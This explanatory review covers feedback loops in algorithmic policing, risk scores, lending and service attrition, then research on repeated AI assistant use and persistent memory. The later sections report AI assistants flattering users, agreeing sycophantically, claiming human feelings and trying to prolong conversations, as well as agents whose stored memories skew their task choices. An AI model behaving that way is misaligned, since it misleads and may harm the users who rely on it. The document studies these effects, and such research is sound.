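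The model's outcome is more extreme when crime rates differ even slightly. If a visit finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B, B eventually gets all the patrols, though this can take a very long time. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, B typically reaches three-quarters of the patrols only after more than 20 million recorded crimes. The shift is faster if old incidents drop out of the data, as they do in PredPol, a commercial system that Ensign and colleagues also tested.

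Residents' crime reports reduce the problem because they enter the data regardless of where police patrol. For the two Oakland districts, estimated drug use would justify sending 57% of patrols to the first. When the data include only crimes that police discover, the model sends all patrols there. Giving residents' reports equal weight lowers that share to about 60%, assuming that people report crime at the same rate everywhere.

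Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding a larger share of the incidents from heavily patrolled districts. Suppose the officer spends 90 days in A and 10 in B, and finds one crime a day. The records show 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Keeping 10% of the incidents from A and 90% of those from B leaves nine from each, which correctly shows equal crime. In the urn model, the officer who finds a crime draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two colours differ. A related method keeps every incident but divides each district's count by its chance of being patrolled, giving 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 10/0.1 = 100 for B. Neither method works for a district that gets no patrols.

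In 300 simulated years of using PredPol in Oakland, its predictions varied widely between runs. After the correction, they stayed around the right level but were still noisy. The correction removes the effect of where officers go, but not the effect of how they behave once there. If A and B have the same amount of crime, but officers record every offence they see in A and only half of those they see in B, A will seem to have twice as much crime.

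This affects which residents get a criminal record. If A gets 90% of the patrols, someone who commits an offence there is about nine times as likely to meet an officer while doing it as someone who commits the same offence in B.

### One defendant, many risk scores

Laufer, in *Modeling Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Risk Assessments*, applies the urn to one person whom officials assess repeatedly, such as someone on parole. A high-risk label can lead to a curfew that costs the person a job, or to a longer record, and either may raise the next score. If p_i is the chance of a high-risk label at assessment i, and X_i−1 is 1 if the previous label was high risk and 0 if it was low,

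p_i = p_i−1 × i/(i + 1) + X_i−1 × 1/(i + 1)

Suppose two identical parolees each start with a 50% chance of being labeled high-risk. By luck, one is labeled high-risk and the other low-risk. Their chances of a high-risk label at the second assessment are then 67% and 33%. If each gets the same label twice more, their chances at the fourth are 80% and 20%. Each later label changes the chances less, so early luck has the most influence.

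How far people diverge depends on how much each label affects them. When labels have a tenth of this effect, more than nine in ten people end up with a long-run chance between 30% and 70%. When labels have ten times the effect, about four in five end up below 10% or above 90%, although everyone started out the same.

Laufer points out that the studies used to validate these tools would miss this. They typically test whether people with high scores on one assessment are rearrested more often over the next year or two. If a label also changes the risk of rearrest, a study that starts after several assessments could find the scores accurate. As with Heckman's urns, the parolees' histories would look like those of people who had always differed in risk.

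Laufer also warns that a tiny bias can grow over repeated assessments, but whether it does depends on where the bias enters. If one group starts at 52% and another at 50%, the average gap in this model stays at two percentage points. If each assessment adds one percentage point of bias against a group, the gap grows to about 2.5 points by the tenth assessment.

The model is theoretical, but *Compounding Injustice* (Laufer, 2019), an undergraduate thesis, also analysed Philadelphia court records and found evidence that incarceration leads to more convictions later. The analysis adjusted for known risk factors, but judges may have responded to things the records don't contain. In the study of randomly assigned bail judges, pretrial detention led to more convictions but had no net effect on future crime. Because risk tools count past convictions, a detained defendant could score higher next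 time without behaving any differently.

### Errors that leave no trace

Because of selective labels, a lender can keep repeating a wrongful refusal without finding out. Suppose a lender requires an 80% repayment rate and tries ten loans to a new kind of applicant, such as people who have just moved to the country, 90% of whom would repay. There is still a 7% chance that three or more of the ten default, in which case the lender sees a repayment rate of 70% or less and stops lending to such people. It then gets no more repayment data that could correct its estimate, so a newcomer who applies every year will be refused each time.

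Measuring fairness only among accepted people can completely hide a gap between groups. Suppose a lender approves 90% of the creditworthy applicants in group A and 50% of those in group B. Among accepted people, the approval rate for creditworthy applicants is 100% in both groups by definition. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* points out that equal opportunity measured this way is satisfied whatever the lender does. The paper also proves that, for two other fairness measures, a zero gap among accepted people doesn't guarantee a zero gap overall.

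A lender can predict the missing outcomes, but the predictions may repeat the original mistake. The resulting error in a group's average is the share of the group the lender refused, multiplied by the average prediction error for those people. Suppose the lender refuses half of group B and predicts that 30% of the people it refused would have repaid, when the true figure is 50%. It will conclude that 70% of its refusals were correct, when only 50% were. Because refusals are half of its decisions about B, its measured accuracy for the group is ten percentage points too high.

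The paper's solution, a learning program called SELLF, gives more weight to accepted people who resemble the rejected ones. Its training also discourages treating the two sets of people too differently, so that it keeps getting evidence about applicants it would otherwise refuse. In a simulated lending market, the gap between the groups' approval rates for creditworthy applicants was 38 percentage points with a program that optimized only for profit, 37 with an existing fairness method that used only accepted people's outcomes, and 3 with SELLF.

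SELLF cost the lender about three-fifths of the gain it made when it sought only profit. Its initial 1,000 units of money grew to 1,246 under SELLF, compared with 1,625 when it sought only profit. The theory assumes that everyone who might be refused had some chance of acceptance at an earlier stage. When the program refused outright anyone with less than a 25% chance of approval, the gap was still only 5 points. But people below such a cut-off could be refused every time, and the gap between group averages wouldn't show it.

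### When badly served users leave

Some people disappear from the data by choice. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a service, such as speech recognition, that retrains on its current users. The more errors a group experiences, the more of its members leave, and the less the next version learns about them. The number of users from group k changes by

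users next round = users now × ν(R_k) + b_k

where R_k is the group's error rate, ν is the share of users who stay at that error rate, and b_k is the number of newcomers.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups join every month, and the share of each group that leaves each month equals the model's error rate for that group. Each group's size then settles at 1,000 divided by its error rate. The developer can choose between two models.

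| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, group A | 20% | 5% |
| Error rate, group B | 20% | 50% |
| Users from A in the long run | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Users from B in the long run | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Average error among current users | 20% | 9% |
| Average error among newcomers | 20% | 27.5% |

With equal numbers of users, the developer prefers model 1. If B ever falls below a third of users, model 2 has the lower average error, and a developer who looks only at that average will switch. More of B's users then leave, which lowers the average further. The service ends up with half its original average error rate, but it gives the remaining users in B a wrong result half the time.

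Hashimoto and colleagues show that a service can drift into this even when it starts out fair. In their simulation, two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Small random differences accumulated, and after about 300 rounds one group's accuracy usually collapsed. Their remedy, distributionally robust optimisation, gives more weight to the model's largest errors during training. It sets any error below a threshold to zero and squares the excess above it. With a threshold of 1, an error of size 3 counts 16 times as much as one of 1.5. This kept both groups' accuracy at around 80% in the simulation, without the developer knowing who belonged to which group.

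They also tested the idea on people, using autocomplete systems trained on tweets in African-American English and standard American English. Online workers retyped ten tweets with one of the systems, rated it and said whether they would keep using it. For the African-American English tweets, the new training method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would continue from 70% to 85%. Results for the other tweets were slightly worse. If those retention rates lasted, the number of minority users would eventually double. But the 1,000 workers were copying assigned text rather than writing in their own dialect, and the researchers simulated all the later rounds instead of observing whether workers came back.

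Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for loans or criminal justice, where the people it protects might not be the groups that have suffered discrimination. The right remedy also depends on why people leave. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) finds that equalising groups' losses can keep their shares of users stable if people leave because of those losses. If they leave for another reason, the same rule can make a shrinking group shrink further.

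### Accurate records of past wrongs

Better data can correct errors, but if an earlier wrong changed the facts, accurate data will still reflect that wrong. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, describes Darnell, an invented loan applicant whose income is low because employers discriminated against him. A lender may be right that someone with his income is less likely to repay. If the lender looks at his credit history or health instead, it may be measuring other effects of the same discrimination.

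Hellman (2017), in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, argues that if an action would compound a prior injustice, that counts against it. A lender compounds an injustice if it bases its decision on the injustice or its immediate effects, and so makes the victim's situation worse. In Hellman's clearest example, a life insurer charges a woman more because her partner's abuse puts her at greater risk of dying. She traces the idea to a 1969 employment law ruling against a seniority system that kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs.

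An obvious objection is that accurate predictions have to use facts like these. Eidelson (2021) observes in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* that disadvantage makes bad outcomes more likely. An algorithm that did not predict worse outcomes for disadvantaged groups would therefore be distorted, unless the disadvantage did them no harm. A lender that ignored every fact influenced by past wrongs would have little information left to use.

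Hellman replies that other reasons can outweigh her principle. An employer may still reject someone who can't do the job, so the principle might help only candidates just below the cutoff. In the insurer's case, she thinks the principle is strong enough to rule out the higher price. An insurer that acted alone could lose customers to cheaper rivals, so a law may have to apply to all insurers. She accepts that nobody can be certain why two things are correlated, but thinks a decision-maker can act on the best available evidence.

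Eidelson agrees that accuracy doesn't settle the matter but gives a different reason. When inequality follows lines such as race and sex, it reinforces stereotypes and isolates whole communities. Decisions based on accurate predictions reproduce that pattern, and this would be bad even if the pattern had arisen innocently. Eidelson suspects that Hellman's examples also draw on a more general concern for people who are already badly off. Lippert-Rasmussen similarly argues in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* that some of the principle's appeal comes from a separate duty of proportionality.

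The difference matters for someone who is repeatedly refused but belongs to no disadvantaged group. If a wrongful refusal pushed him into debt, Eidelson's argument about patterns gives the next lender no particular reason to help him. Hellman's argument does give a reason if the refusal was an injustice and not just bad luck, and she leaves open whether bad luck should count too. Her argument seems strongest when the same lender made the original mistake, but even then another loan would help him only if he could repay it.

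### Recovering the missing outcomes

A lender can learn about the people it refuses by approving a few of them at random. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) limits this exploration to applicants who are neither clear approvals nor clear refusals. Suppose a lender that breaks even at an 80% repayment rate has 1,000 applicants whose predicted rate is 75%, and it lends to 50 of them at random. Breaking even at 80% means that a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, so the lender expects to lose about the profit on 12 or 13 repaid loans. If these applicants' true repayment rate is 90%, about 45 of the 50 will repay instead of the predicted 37 or 38, and the lender will have good reason to lower its cut-off.

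Exploration isn't always enough. In Lee and colleagues' simulations of ten quarters of lending, the methods that approved extra applicants performed much like the one that didn't. Another method, which also estimated the value of refused loans, did better when the recorded outcomes were biased. Exploration can also be legally risky, because two very similar applicants may get different answers. A 2020 design by Niki Kilbertus and others reduces the risk to applicants by approving everyone the model would normally approve and using chance only for the rest.

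For many other decisions, an auditor can check rejections without reversing them at random. An agency could ask staff to decide a random sample of denied benefit claims again, without seeing the software's answer. If they find no wrongful denials among 300, the true share is probably below 1%. They should collect fresh information from the claimants, since staff who read the same misleading file may repeat the software's mistake. Sampling people and checking all their denials is also better than sampling individual denials, because someone with ten denials would be ten times as likely to be in a sample of denials, but the auditor would see only one of the ten.

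To account for people who leave, an evaluator can follow everyone who joined in a given month and keep them in the results after they stop using the service. In the two-model example, this would have shown that the error rate for newcomers rose from 20% to 27.5% while the average for current users fell to 9%. The evaluator also needs to ask some of those who left why they did, because an agency's error rate looks the same whether a claimant stopped applying for benefits after finding a job or gave up after several wrongful denials.

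## What repeated use of AI assistants does to people: trials and usage logs

Every reply from an AI assistant involves decisions about the user, even though the assistant doesn't grant loans or benefits. Suppose Dana tells an assistant about a quarrel with her sister over an unpaid debt. The assistant can take her side, question her account, recommend an apology or refuse to judge. If she asks for help several evenings a week, the same system makes hundreds of such choices about her in a year.

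Over that year she describes ten quarrels to the assistant, which takes her side every time, though she is in the right in only five. A reviewer who sees only one reply will probably approve it, because it is kind and fits the only account available. All ten replies together are better evidence that the assistant favors her, because an adviser equally likely to take either side would agree with her ten times in a row less than once in a thousand. But even the full transcript doesn't show whether she has stopped speaking to her sister.

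Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating cumulative harm because safety work concentrates on catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They give three reasons why gradual harm is easy to miss. No striking event draws attention to it. Its cause is hard to establish, since someone who is isolated after using an assistant may have turned to it because they were already isolated. It is also harder to measure than whether a reply breaks a rule. They conclude that a sample of replies with nothing wrong in it doesn't show that a system is safe for sustained use. They don't claim that repeated use is harmful, which only evidence about people could establish.

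### Four randomised trials

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 2,028 British adults chatted every weekday with a randomly assigned version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The researchers created five versions, altering the model's internal activations to make each one warmer or colder towards the user. The warm versions joked, claimed to have emotions and experiences, and expressed interest in their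 relationship with the user. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or British politics, and whether the model could draw on their earlier chats.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to affirm whatever the user thinks. The longest study in the paper included 1,364 American adults. Over three weeks, participants had twelve conversations with an assistant that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a fourth group used no assistant. The conversations covered topics where agreement could do damage, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

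Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, analysed data from 992 people who sought relationship advice from an assistant for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The assistant had either no information about the person, summaries of their earlier conversations, or a profile based on a survey.

The table lists the main randomised comparisons. The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's results vary.

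| Trial | Comparison | Difference found | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice; type of topic | None, in the updated results | Loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence, problematic use |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold model | Sadness when chats end, 6 points higher out of 100; interest in future AI companionship, 6 points higher | Emotional health, social health |
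| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreeing or neutral assistant | Satisfaction with social interactions, lower (d = 0.20); preference for advice from people over AI, weaker (d = 0.19) | Time spent with others, feeling understood by people, intellectual humility |
| Akbulut and colleagues | With or without personal information | Willingness to follow advice after the first session, lower (d = 0.35 to 0.41) | Closeness to the assistant, acceptance of impossible suggestions, regret |

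The first version of the Fang paper reported that voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time chatting. But the voices made people chat for longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice against 4.4 with text, so matching on minutes compares ordinary voice users with unusually keen text users. As with the credit score in the rent example, adjusting for something the treatment has changed can bias a randomised comparison. The updated version, *How AI and human behaviors shape psychosocial effects of chatbot use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

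### Attachment, satisfaction and health

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people with warm models and people with cold ones had the same average emotional health after a month. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so the trial would easily have detected an average effect as large as the differences in the table. But the warm models could still have seriously harmed a few people. If they had lowered emotional health by one standard deviation in 2% of users and had no effect on everyone else, the average would have fallen by only 0.02 standard deviations.

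People who spent the month discussing emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who had just one conversation. Compared with this group, people who discussed emotional matters for a month did about as well, and people who discussed politics did slightly better. This suggests that the emotional conversations didn't harm people but lacked a small benefit that the political ones had. However, people weren't randomly assigned between the two studies.

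The same trial offers some evidence that people can want an assistant more while enjoying it less. Participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. Most of that rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may reflect the end of the study more than steadily deepening attachment.

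Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether they came to like and want the assistant more or less, and 23% wanted it more while liking it less. This is not an estimate of how many people became dependent, because everyone falls into one of the four combinations and random variation alone would put many people in each. A more useful result is that for every 23 people assigned to a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more ended up wanting the assistant more while liking it less.

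Ibrahim and colleagues found a small fall in social satisfaction that is relevant to ordinary users. On a seven-point scale, people with the agreeing assistant averaged 5.51 and people with the neutral one averaged 5.70. The average person in the first group was less satisfied than about 58% of the second. Both groups spent as much time with other people. The finding needs repeating, because the team had preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure and three of the trial's four main outcomes showed no significant effect.

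Ibrahim and colleagues think the agreeing assistant raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Its users felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people in their lives (a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group), and this narrower gap statistically accounted for much of the fall in satisfaction. But the trial randomised only the assistant's style, so the narrower gap may not have caused the fall. People growing dissatisfied with their friends for another reason would also have reported a narrower gap.

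Neither assistant in that comparison was ordinary. The researchers instructed the first to agree and used a second program to remove validating language from the neutral assistant's replies. A commercial assistant probably behaves somewhere in between, in which case its effect would be smaller than the one in the trial.

### Whether the effects build up

An effect can last without growing. In the trial of agreeing assistants, the shift towards seeking advice from AI appeared early and persisted for all three weeks. Participants increasingly felt that the assistant understood them, and this feeling grew faster in the agreeing group, although the assistant started each conversation with no record of the previous one. Their mood after conversations and their certainty about their own views stayed level or declined slightly.

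A constant effect can still cause cumulative harm because the losses add up over time. Someone whose satisfaction with other people is 0.19 points lower for a year has lost about four times as much as someone who recovers after three months. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that three weeks is too short to show whether the effect would strengthen or level off over months or years.

In the five-day trial, by contrast, many ratings climbed steadily. Closeness to the assistant rose by 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points from the first session to the fifth, while the groups' averages differed by at most 0.06 points. Participants also came to see the assistant as more competent and more useful, and reported more intimate conversations. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure drove these changes more than personalisation did.

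The trial provides stronger evidence against a large effect of personalisation than for an effect of exposure. It randomised who got a personalised assistant, but everyone had five days of conversations. No comparison group filled in the same questionnaires without using an assistant, so the trend could partly reflect growing familiarity with the questions or the change of topic each day. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, the analysis left out the 108 who didn't finish all five. Those who felt less close to the assistant may have been more likely to quit.

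Personalisation did have some effects. At the end of the first day, both personalised groups were less willing to follow the assistant's advice than the group without personalisation, although the gap narrowed later. The assistant that used summaries to remember conversations had no earlier ones to draw on that day, so the instructions to personalise probably caused the difference in its group. By the end of the trial, participants in that group and in the group without personalisation were less comfortable asking people for advice, while those in the survey group were as comfortable as before asking friends and experts. In the four-week trial, access to earlier chats also had mostly null effects on users, even though they noticed it.

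### Why heavy use can't be read as a cause

In the updated Fang results, people who voluntarily used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever condition they were in. This doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond a minimum of five minutes a day. Their actual averages ranged from 1 minute a day to almost 28.

An invented example shows how misleading such a pattern can be. Suppose 1,000 people start a month equally lonely, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone. During the month, 200 of them go through a break-up or another loss. They end the month at 3 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, and everyone else ends it at 2. Of the 200, 60% become heavy users, compared with 20% of the others.

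| | Suffered a loss | No loss | Average loneliness at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 120 | 160 | 2.43 |
| Light users | 80 | 640 | 2.11 |

Heavy users end the month 0.32 points lonelier than light users, though the chatbot had no effect on them. Adjusting for loneliness at the start, as Fang and colleagues did in their first version, wouldn't remove this gap, because everyone started equally lonely. Even if heavy use lowered loneliness by 0.2 points, heavy users would still finish lonelier than light users.

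The association may still be partly causal. A person who spends the evening with a chatbot has less time for friends, and the resulting loneliness could lead to more chatting. An observer who sees only minutes of use and outcomes can't distinguish this feedback loop from the example above. This is the same as Heckman's problem, with self-chosen chatbot use in place of a spell of unemployment.

The random assignment in the Fang trial changed how long people chatted, but using it to estimate the effect of time, as other researchers use differences between strict and lenient caseworkers, wouldn't work well. The expressive voice added less than two minutes a day, and it could affect loneliness in ways unrelated to time. A better test would assign some people to five minutes a day and others to thirty. Kirk and colleagues randomised how warm the model was. They found that a moderately warm model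 produced the most attachment and the warmest version produced less, so the effect of warmth isn't linear, and the effect of time may not be either.

People also choose the style of assistant they use. When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable one, often because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Outside a trial, people who use an agreeable assistant will therefore differ from other users before it has affected them.

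### What usage logs add

Usage logs cover far more conversations than a trial does, and the users choose when to chat. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) analysed 812,650 conversations between 11,905 people and Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. They compared each person's early and later conversations, and also sampled conversations from all users each day.

Across all Copilot users, simple factual look-ups fell from 62% of tasks to 49%, while requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%. Most of the population trend came from new users who arrived with different habits. The complexity of a typical person's messages rose by only 6% to 10%, about a third of the change across the population.

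Monthly averages can mislead anyone trying to detect harm, because they can change when new people join even if no existing user changes. Suppose 1,000 users each send the assistant the same number of messages, and one in ten is always about loneliness. If another 1,000 people join who send just as many messages, but two in ten about loneliness, the overall share rises from 10% to 15%. The average would suggest that users were growing lonelier, even though nobody had.

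Hicke and Tomlinson also found that, even in their first conversations, frequent users wrote more complex messages and used Copilot more for professional work than occasional users did. These differences were about ten times larger than the changes within individuals. This suggests that these habits mostly reflect existing differences between users, with little sign that use changed occasional users' habits substantially. Loneliness and dependence may not follow the same pattern.

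Experience with one AI system can also carry over to another. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 people who already used AI companions chat once a week with a plain research chatbot. By the third week, their views of the chatbot had begun to converge on their views of their own companions. A log that starts with someone's first conversation on a new service may therefore omit earlier experience that shaped how they use it.

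Logs also don't directly record what happens to the person. Hicke and Tomlinson measured things like message length, type of task and whether the assistant completed it. Even completion was hard to judge, and two human annotators agreed on only 62% of a sample. Averages can also hide opposite changes in different people. When someone's conversations stop, the log doesn't show why.

### The case for long-term measurement

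The average effects in the trials give mixed support to the idea of trajectory neglect. They do support the warning that a single session can mislead. People at first found the warm models more engaging than the cold ones, but that advantage shrank by more than half over the month, partly because people came to find the cold models more engaging. A month with a warm model also raised people's interest in future AI companionship, while a single conversation had no detectable effect four weeks later. Developers who train models on people's immediate preferences would miss these changes.

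Li and colleagues also make the stronger claim that accumulating harms deserve sustained attention, just as existential risks do. They are right that a serious harm can be hard to see, but that difficulty isn't evidence of serious harm, and the measured effects are small or absent over the periods studied. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that small effects could matter across hundreds of millions of users. Small benefits would add up in the same way, so the number of users doesn't show whether assistants do more harm than good.

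Repeated use can feel helpful. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 people an emotional support assistant for 14 days. Participants' mood was more positive after guided conversations, and they rated these conversations as more helpful over time. With so few people, all using the same assistant, the study can't show that it improved their lives. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term reductions in depression and anxiety but no significant long-term effect. Most of those trials reported no follow-up beyond eight weeks, so lasting benefits are about as poorly documented as lasting harms.

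Li and colleagues argue that the long-term evidence required should be in proportion to the product, with much less for a tool that does one isolated task than for a permanent personal adviser. This is their answer to the objection that demanding such evidence is expensive and would delay useful products. It seems reasonable, though it leaves open what to do about a general assistant that people adopt for homework or spreadsheets and later use as a confidant.

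Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, propose a programme for collecting such evidence. They want researchers to treat a language model as an intervention, like a drug or a teaching method, and measure its effects on people. The programme has three parts: measures of how people change, datasets that cover long periods of use, and training methods that reduce the harms found.

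Many of the measures already exist as psychological scales, which are sets of questions whose combined score estimates something that can't be observed directly, such as loneliness. Researchers have checked these scales on large groups. Other scales cover dependence on technology, mental effort, confidence in one's abilities, moral and political values, and the sense that life has a purpose. The choice of scale can determine the result. Ibrahim and colleagues would have found no effect on social life if they had measured only time spent with other people, but would have found harm if they had measured only satisfaction.

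Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues also discuss estimating such scores from what people write to an assistant, which would spare users the questionnaires. One mention of depressive thoughts may mean little, but mentions that become more frequent over several months could be a warning. Mitchell and colleagues caution that such estimates may not measure what they are supposed to, and that without proper validation they are weak approximations that apply only in a particular context.

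Two of the studies above show how text can mislead. People in the Quan study wrote shorter messages over time while rating the assistant as more helpful, so a program that treated shorter messages as a sign of lost interest would have got the trend backwards. In the five-day trial, the questionnaires showed no difference in self-disclosure between groups, but the number of personal details in the messages rose by about 0.25 per session when the assistant remembered conversations and 0.16 when it had no personal information. People may not have noticed how much they were revealing, or the two methods may have measured different things.

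A text-based detector also makes repeated decisions about the same person, so its false alarms can add up over many sessions, especially for someone whose dry humour it keeps misclassifying.

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues point out that trials have weaknesses too. People drop out, volunteers aren't typical, and participants who know researchers will read their conversations may hold back. They also write that several studies indicate that chatbots can increase loneliness. The work they cite belongs to the same project as the Fang trial, which had no group without a chatbot and showed no significant effect of any assigned condition in its updated results. On present evidence, it would be safer to say that chatbot use can be associated with loneliness.

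### What short benchmarks miss

Benchmarks are much cheaper than trials and can cover new models within days. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models flatter users, claim human feelings, present themselves as a substitute for human relationships or try to prolong the conversation. It gave 969 opening messages to 26 models, and another model judged the replies on 3,147 checks. Grok 4.7 failed the fewest checks (13.8%), followed by GPT-6 Astra (19.2%). GPT-4o, the model used in two of the four trials, failed about 40%, so results from those trials may not carry over to current assistants.

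These percentages don't measure how often ordinary users would encounter such behaviour, because Huang and colleagues selected or rewrote the messages to provoke it. The messages came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that over-represents unusually experienced users, according to Hicke and Tomlinson. The percentages also don't measure harm to users. The benchmark counts flattery and a false claim to have a body as one violation each, though their effects on someone who hears them every evening could be quite different.

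Huang and colleagues added 229 conversations of two to five turns, and most models they tested on both sets ranked in a similar order. Even five turns is very short compared with the three-week trial of agreeing assistants, in which participants had at least seven turns in each of twelve conversations, or at least 84 in all. The benchmark excludes long-term interaction, including whether a product helps people stick to limits on their use.

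The longer conversations can't capture feedback either. Each model replies to messages that a real person once sent to ChatGPT, so the person's next message responds to ChatGPT, not to the model being tested. If that model flatters the user in its second reply, the user's third message stays the same. The test can't show whether flattery would have led the person to confide more or to come back the next evening.

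## Assistants and agents that remember the person

An assistant without memory starts each conversation with no information about Dana, so if it misjudges her on Monday, it may still judge her correctly on Tuesday. An assistant with persistent memory stores information about a user and reuses it in later sessions, so Monday's misjudgment can affect every later conversation.

### How a remark becomes a memory

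The language model usually stays the same between sessions. Other software saves text about the user and adds some or all of it to the model's input next time. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) describes the main designs. Mem0, an open-source memory system, extracts single facts from a conversation, such as a peanut allergy. Other systems let the model manage its own notes. These systems store the entries in files, a searchable database or a network of linked facts. When the user makes a new request, they retrieve the entries whose wording or meaning seems closest to it and add them to the model's input. The simplest design gives the model every past conversation in full.

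Information can get lost at each step. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that memory systems often dropped the context of a remark when they stored it, so a preference from one part of a person's life became a general instruction.

### One wrong note, three wrong answers

In March, Dana's sister misses three loan payments, and Dana asks her assistant to help write to the lender. The assistant wrongly saves the note "User has missed three loan payments" and retrieves it for three later requests. *HabitusMem* (2026) tests for a similar confusion, between tea a user bought for herself and tea she bought for her sister's birthday.

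| Dana's request | Reply with the false note | Reply without it |
|---|---|---|
| April: compare car loans | Lists only lenders for people with poor credit | Includes cheaper mainstream lenders |
| June: draft a letter to a landlord | Apologises for past missed payments | Doesn't mention payments |
| September: should she dispute a loan refusal? | Says the refusal was probably justified | Suggests checking her credit file for errors |

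Suppose an assistant misreads 5% of users in this way. If it judges each user afresh for each task, the chance of getting all three tasks wrong is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If it judges each user once and always reuses the result, the chance is 1 in 20. The error rate per reply is 5% in both cases, but memory raises the intraclass correlation from 0 to 1. Real systems fall in between, because they don't retrieve every note and the user may correct them. Deleting the mistaken note would prevent all the later errors.

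### From names to whole profiles

Early tests of whether chatbots treat users differently relied on users' names, which ChatGPT could keep in its memory. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI compared ChatGPT's replies to the same requests when only the user's name changed. They found no difference in overall quality, and fewer than 1% of the differences between replies reflected a harmful stereotype. Even if only one reply in a thousand contained a harmful stereotype, someone who received 700 replies a year would have about an even chance of getting at least one that year.

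Researchers have since studied the fuller profiles that memory systems build. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding with questions about people other than the user. In one, Kevin unexpectedly gets a promotion, and the model must choose what he most likely feels. The researchers dropped nine of the 42 questions because annotators thought the answer might depend on who was asking. They tested each model with no stored profile and with profiles of 30 invented users. Each user had an advantaged version (such as wealthy and well connected) and a disadvantaged one.

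| Model | Correct, no profile | Correct, advantaged user | Correct, disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Six models were significantly more accurate for advantaged users, by 1.3 to 5.2 percentage points, while Qwen2.5 7B was more accurate for disadvantaged ones. Even a gap of 5.2 points is less than two questions out of 33. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whether the user had a profile mattered much more than which kind of profile it was. All these models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current assistants. The design is still useful because the right answer to each question doesn't depend on the user.

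### Preferences that spill into other tasks

A stored preference can do more harm when an agent acts on it. Dabas and colleagues tested eight models on 105 professional tasks that required choosing settings for a software tool. They tested each model with no memories, with neutral memories, and with memories that reflected a trait such as impatience or thrift. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to choose between a quick and a comprehensive check before merging a large product catalogue.

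The researchers measured the share of critical settings that changed for the worse compared with the no-memory run. Depending on the model, the share was 5% to 12% with neutral memories and 38% to 83% with trait memories. The neutral-memory results show that extra text alone wasn't responsible for most of the change.

These are worst-case figures because the team used an automated process to rewrite each scenario over four attempts, looking for the version that most affected GPT-5.2. When they replaced the memories with ones written for other scenarios about the same trait, Gemini 3.1 Pro showed 85% of the original effect, but GPT-5.4 showed only 41%.

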